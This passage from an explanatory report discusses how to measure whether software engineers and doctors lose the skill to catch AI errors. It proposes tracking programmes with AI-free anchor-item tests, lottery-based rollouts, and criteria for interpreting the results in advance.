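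| Incident count | Incidents are rare and may come to light late | Find out whether a reviewer saw the faulty item and passed it |
| Training hours | People can attend without learning | Test people before and after |

Incident counts are especially unreliable in small groups. A hospital department that averages four serious incidents a year will have eight or more in about one year in 20 by chance. A year with none could mean that reviewers caught every error, that the AI made few, or that nobody has discovered the harm yet.

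Better AI-assisted work can even accompany weaker skill. The Decoder reports that among students who used AI and had above-average homework scores, higher homework grades went with worse exam results. In the logic-puzzle study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people's performance with AI help overestimated how well they later did alone. For people who hadn't asked for help, earlier performance slightly underestimated how well they later did.

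Surveys of confidence have a different weakness. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed AI users three times and interpreted changes in their confidence as a sign of lost skill. But people may become less confident in their checking because they have lost skill or because they have discovered how hard AI errors are to find, and only a test of their skill can distinguish the two.

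The most helpful records are counts of the work people did without AI, which don't measure skill but help to explain why it changed. In Tuck School of Business' *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, a podcast about a model of workers who use AI, Alva Taylor advises managers to test whether staff can still detect errors instead of checking only the quality of their work. His colleague Rob Shumsky adds that making skills easier to relearn can make people less vigilant, because they expect to catch up later. A company that offers retraining should therefore keep testing whether its staff can detect errors.

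### A programme for software

A group of software companies could run a tracking programme with a university, which would hold the individual scores. Twice a year, each engineer would review 40 short code changes, some of them faulty, without AI. At ten minutes a change, each round would take about seven hours.

Some of the changes would be anchor items, which stay the same from year to year. Suppose the overall catch rate falls from 70% to 60% over three years, but only from 70% to 69% on the anchor items. Most of the fall then probably comes from harder new items. No engineer should see the same anchor item twice, and a bank of 200 would let each engineer review 20 a year for ten years.

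The university would link the scores to review logs. These should separate careful reviews from quick ones, because a simple count can overstate how much practice people get. At the company He and colleagues studied, most of the extra reviews were silent approvals. The logs should also record who wrote code or traced faults without AI.

The AI-free exercises could be a regular day of work without AI. No AI Fridays, a campaign website for software teams, recommends turning off AI assistants one day a week, and its author has made this compulsory at HTMX, the company he runs. The website doesn't propose any test of whether this works. The tracking programme would check by using a lottery to choose half the teams to start a year before the others, and giving everyone the same tests.

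The lottery would produce the first results about practice after one year. Following juniors would take at least three years, with a test when they arrive and another every six months.

The main bias would come from anchor items that go out of date. If engineers stop using a programming language, they will probably get worse at finding faults in code written in it, but that decline hardly matters for oversight. Experts could retire such items each year and add replacements while enough of the old ones remain for comparison. The companies that volunteer may also care more about skill than most, so the results could be too optimistic for the industry as a whole.

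### A programme for medicine

A national screening service or a professional college would be best placed to run the medical programme, which would combine AI-free sessions, standard sets of cases and tests of trainees.

Each hospital would choose its AI-free sessions by lottery after booking the patients, so that staff couldn't steer easier cases into those sessions. It would also record the reason for each examination and the withdrawal time, which were incomplete or missing in the Polish colonoscopy study. The programme should run for at least a full year before and after a hospital adopts AI, since *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation among the possible explanations for the Polish result.

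Turning off a helpful tool could harm patients. In radiology, doctors can avoid this by saving their own report before they see the AI's, and then using both. That is harder in colonoscopy, where the tool works during the examination. The harm might be small, though. Margondai and colleagues mention a randomised trial by Ladabaum and colleagues (2023) in which the same class of tool didn't improve detection. An ethics board would have to weigh the evidence for each tool.

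Twice a year, doctors would also read a standard set of cases without AI, including some anchor cases. If their scores on this set held steady but they found less in AI-free sessions at work, they would probably still have the skill but be paying less attention in those sessions.

Trainees would take the same tests on arrival and once a year until they qualified. Two or three years should be enough to detect a sizeable loss among experienced doctors, but following several cohorts through specialist training would take closer to ten. The trainee comparison would be the main source of bias, because hospitals that adopt AI early may also teach differently. Choosing by lottery which hospitals get the tool later would deal with this, if the hospitals agreed to the lottery before buying the tool.

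### Results that would count for and against the worry

Researchers should decide before the first test how they will interpret the results. Otherwise, people can explain away any scores that contradict their expectations about whether the skill is being lost.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Without AI, teams that have the tool fall behind those still waiting, and the gap grows | Skill loss |
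| New cohorts arrive as strong as earlier ones but improve more slowly | Failure to learn |
| Scores without AI hold steady, but people catch fewer errors that the AI has called sound | Deference |
| Teams with and without the tool decline equally | A cause other than the tool |
| Scores hold steady despite much less practice | The skill fades slowly, or other work maintains it |

Fan would see evidence of harm if people who delegate more to AI lose more skill, and if this holds in several places after accounting for who chooses to delegate. An experiment should then confirm the effect. Fan would see evidence of benefit if people who keep doing the thinking save time with AI and perform as well or better without it. Fan expects the results to differ with the task, people's expertise and how they use AI, so good results from software companies shouldn't reassure hospitals very much.

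If cheap training could prevent the decline in skill, that would count against the more pessimistic version of the worry. Gan and Gan say that relying on an automated checker need not weaken the reserve of skill if training can maintain it at modest cost.

Finding no statistically significant decline isn't enough to show that people have kept the skill. Suppose a hospital decides in advance that a five-point fall in the catch rate would matter, with the false-alarm rate unchanged. If the estimated change ranges from a two-point fall to a three-point rise, the hospital can rule out a loss of that size. A range from a 12-point fall to a six-point rise is also "not significant", but the hospital can't tell whether a five-point loss has occurred and would need to test more people or wait longer.
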